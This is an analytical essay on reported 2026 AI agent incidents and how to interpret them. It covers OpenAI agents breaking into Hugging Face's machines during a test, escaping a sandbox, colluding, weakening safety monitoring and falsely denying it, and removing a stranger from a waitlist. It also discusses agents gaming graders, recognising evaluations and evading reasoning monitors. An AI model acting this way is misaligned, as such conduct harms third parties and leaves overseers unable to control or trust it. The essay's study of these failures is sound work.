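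The conditions did not fully determine the agents' behaviour. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, but others declined. One wrote that breaking into Hugging Face's machines was "clearly unethical". If agents in the same situation behaved differently, better training might make refusal more common.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the brief describes agents as if they had human minds. They think the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text, given the training data and the input, and should not be read as evidence of intentions. They consider the brief's disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour inadequate, because the panel also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of earning no reward to benefit the group.

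The criticism affects the panel's claim that agents "knowingly" violated instructions more than its claims about the messages and break-ins, which happened whatever the reasoning text means. The claim about knowledge depends much more on that text, for example on an agent's remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The text is still useful evidence of what the agents were doing, whether or not anything like a human intention lay behind it, because OpenAI's monitors could read it and flag the attack.

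Tucker and colleagues' third complaint is that the brief offers a technical fix when it should have emphasised corporate liability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did discuss liability in the brief, calling it "one established way" to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs. It added that causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish for advanced AI. The panel says the brief makes no recommendations and reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Tucker and colleagues can still fairly say that liability deserved more attention.

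Technical evidence would still matter under liability, because a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know which safeguards were available and how well they worked. The company's admission that its monitors could have caught the attack a day earlier might be among the most damaging evidence against it.

The last objection is that the panel is opaque. Tucker and colleagues had already questioned its independence and funding in July. More openness would help readers decide how much to trust the panel, but it would not change what OpenAI's agents did.

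Judged against the brief's text, these complaints are mostly about emphasis. The panel covered security as well as alignment, noted that neither alignment nor technical controls work perfectly, and attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues acknowledge some of these passages but think the rest of the brief outweighs them.

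The incident also cannot show which failure was the main one, because the agents would not have reached Hugging Face without both. A secure sandbox would have contained them, and models that stopped when a task was impossible would not have attacked at all. Officials could more usefully ask which failure is easier and more reliable to prevent. For OpenAI in July, that was probably the lapse in security, though the answer may change if agents become better at getting round security measures.

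### Other cases of misbehaviour

OpenAI had disclosed another incident the day before its July announcement. It had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later, ABC News described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

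Such behavior also occurs in ordinary use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

These examples show that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, but not how often. Nineteen cases would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but much less so in a billion. The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish, so a company that searches carefully and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither.

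In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an experimental study of whether reinforcement learning makes a model favour whatever its grader rewards. In most training this is hard to determine, because the grader rewards what users want, so a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the users.

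They therefore separated the two by taking versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and teaching each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This fits the behaviour of the ExploitGym agents, which kept trying to satisfy an imagined scorer after they had the flag.

The design provides good evidence that the tendency can grow during training. But it covers a single run of an older model, and OpenAI had left out the safety training that a commercial model receives, so the result does not show how strong the tendency is in products or how much safety training reduces it.

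When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it reported that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. The new models did about as well as the old one on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. They did worse on two tests because they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

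### Tests that models recognise

GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement in workplace tasks is less reassuring because the model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. That finding comes from OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it does not recognise a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises 30 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 7.3 per cent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1). If its successor recognises 80 per cent, they will measure 2.8 per cent, less than half the earlier rate, even though the two models would behave equally badly in real use. Nothing shows that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's better results, but testers could not tell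 from such figures alone whether a model had really improved.

The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about how a scorer would judge them, so they plainly had information that they were in a test. This made their behaviour worse, whereas the usual account is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness may therefore bias a result in either direction, since a model may hide bad behaviour from a test of its honesty and cheat aggressively in a test of its skill.

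The 100-fold difference OpenAI reported was between the same model with and without product safeguards, so a test in one setting is a poor guide to the other. Testing without safeguards helps show what the model might do if they failed. To estimate the risk to customers, testers need to examine the product as customers receive it, then check the estimate against records of real use.

Bengio and colleagues were therefore right to warn in February that exploiting loopholes in tests might let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. In July, agents exploiting loopholes also harmed another company during a test, a danger that the report's summary of the problem does not mention.

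### What has happened and what remains a forecast

Seoighe thought the interim report was too negative, and others have called warnings about loss of control speculative. Some of those warnings are no longer speculative. The table uses the same verdicts as before, and its third and fourth statements are paraphrases.

| Date | Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The likelihood of losing control is "debated among researchers" | Held up | Experts disagreed then and still do |
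| January 2025 | More capable agents "will likely present new, significant challenges" | Held up | The prediction came true in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Held up | OpenAI's agents and system cards provide later examples |
| February 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control that people cannot reverse | Held up | Even the more capable agents of July did not prevent OpenAI from stopping them |
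| July 2026 | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking" | Held up | A tested sandbox failed, and no other method has proved reliable against such agents |
| September 2026 | Training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own" | Held up | Agents pursued goals that nobody had assigned, though mostly to pass a test |
| September 2026 | The traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" | Too harsh | Most of the safeguards were not running, and those tested later worked well |

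The last verdict is debatable. It was fair if the panel meant only that developers can no longer rely on a sandbox. But few officials would read it that way, and one who took it literally might give up on monitors that could have stopped the attack.

Agents have now deceived an automated scorer, cooperated with each other without authorisation and escaped from a sandbox. Claims that agents will one day resist every attempt to stop them, or that people will permanently lose control, are still forecasts. One of the outside investigators wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Calling it a warning shot rests on what the agents did, but the claim that it might be the last is a prediction, and the panel declined to estimate the probability of anything comparable.

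A single incident shows that such breaches can happen, but it reveals little about how often they will. If breaches of this kind occur at random at a constant rate, and one occurred in a year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one breach in 40 years to more than five a year. The involvement of 700 agents does not narrow this interval much, because the agents were copying one another and so were not independent observations.

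The incident also can't show whether other developers' models would have done the same. The agents involved were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, both made by OpenAI, and they worked in the same sandboxes.

Outsiders have not examined everything either. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on one week in July and did not investigate the earlier events in training. OpenAI did not pay them, and they reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that their work was never meant to be a full inquiry into causes. METR has called for independent investigations of that kind.

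Such inquiries would help most if companies also reported how many agents they ran and how many they monitored. Assessors could then calculate a rate of misbehaviour for each kind of safeguard and check whether it rose or fell with the next generation of models. The UN panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.
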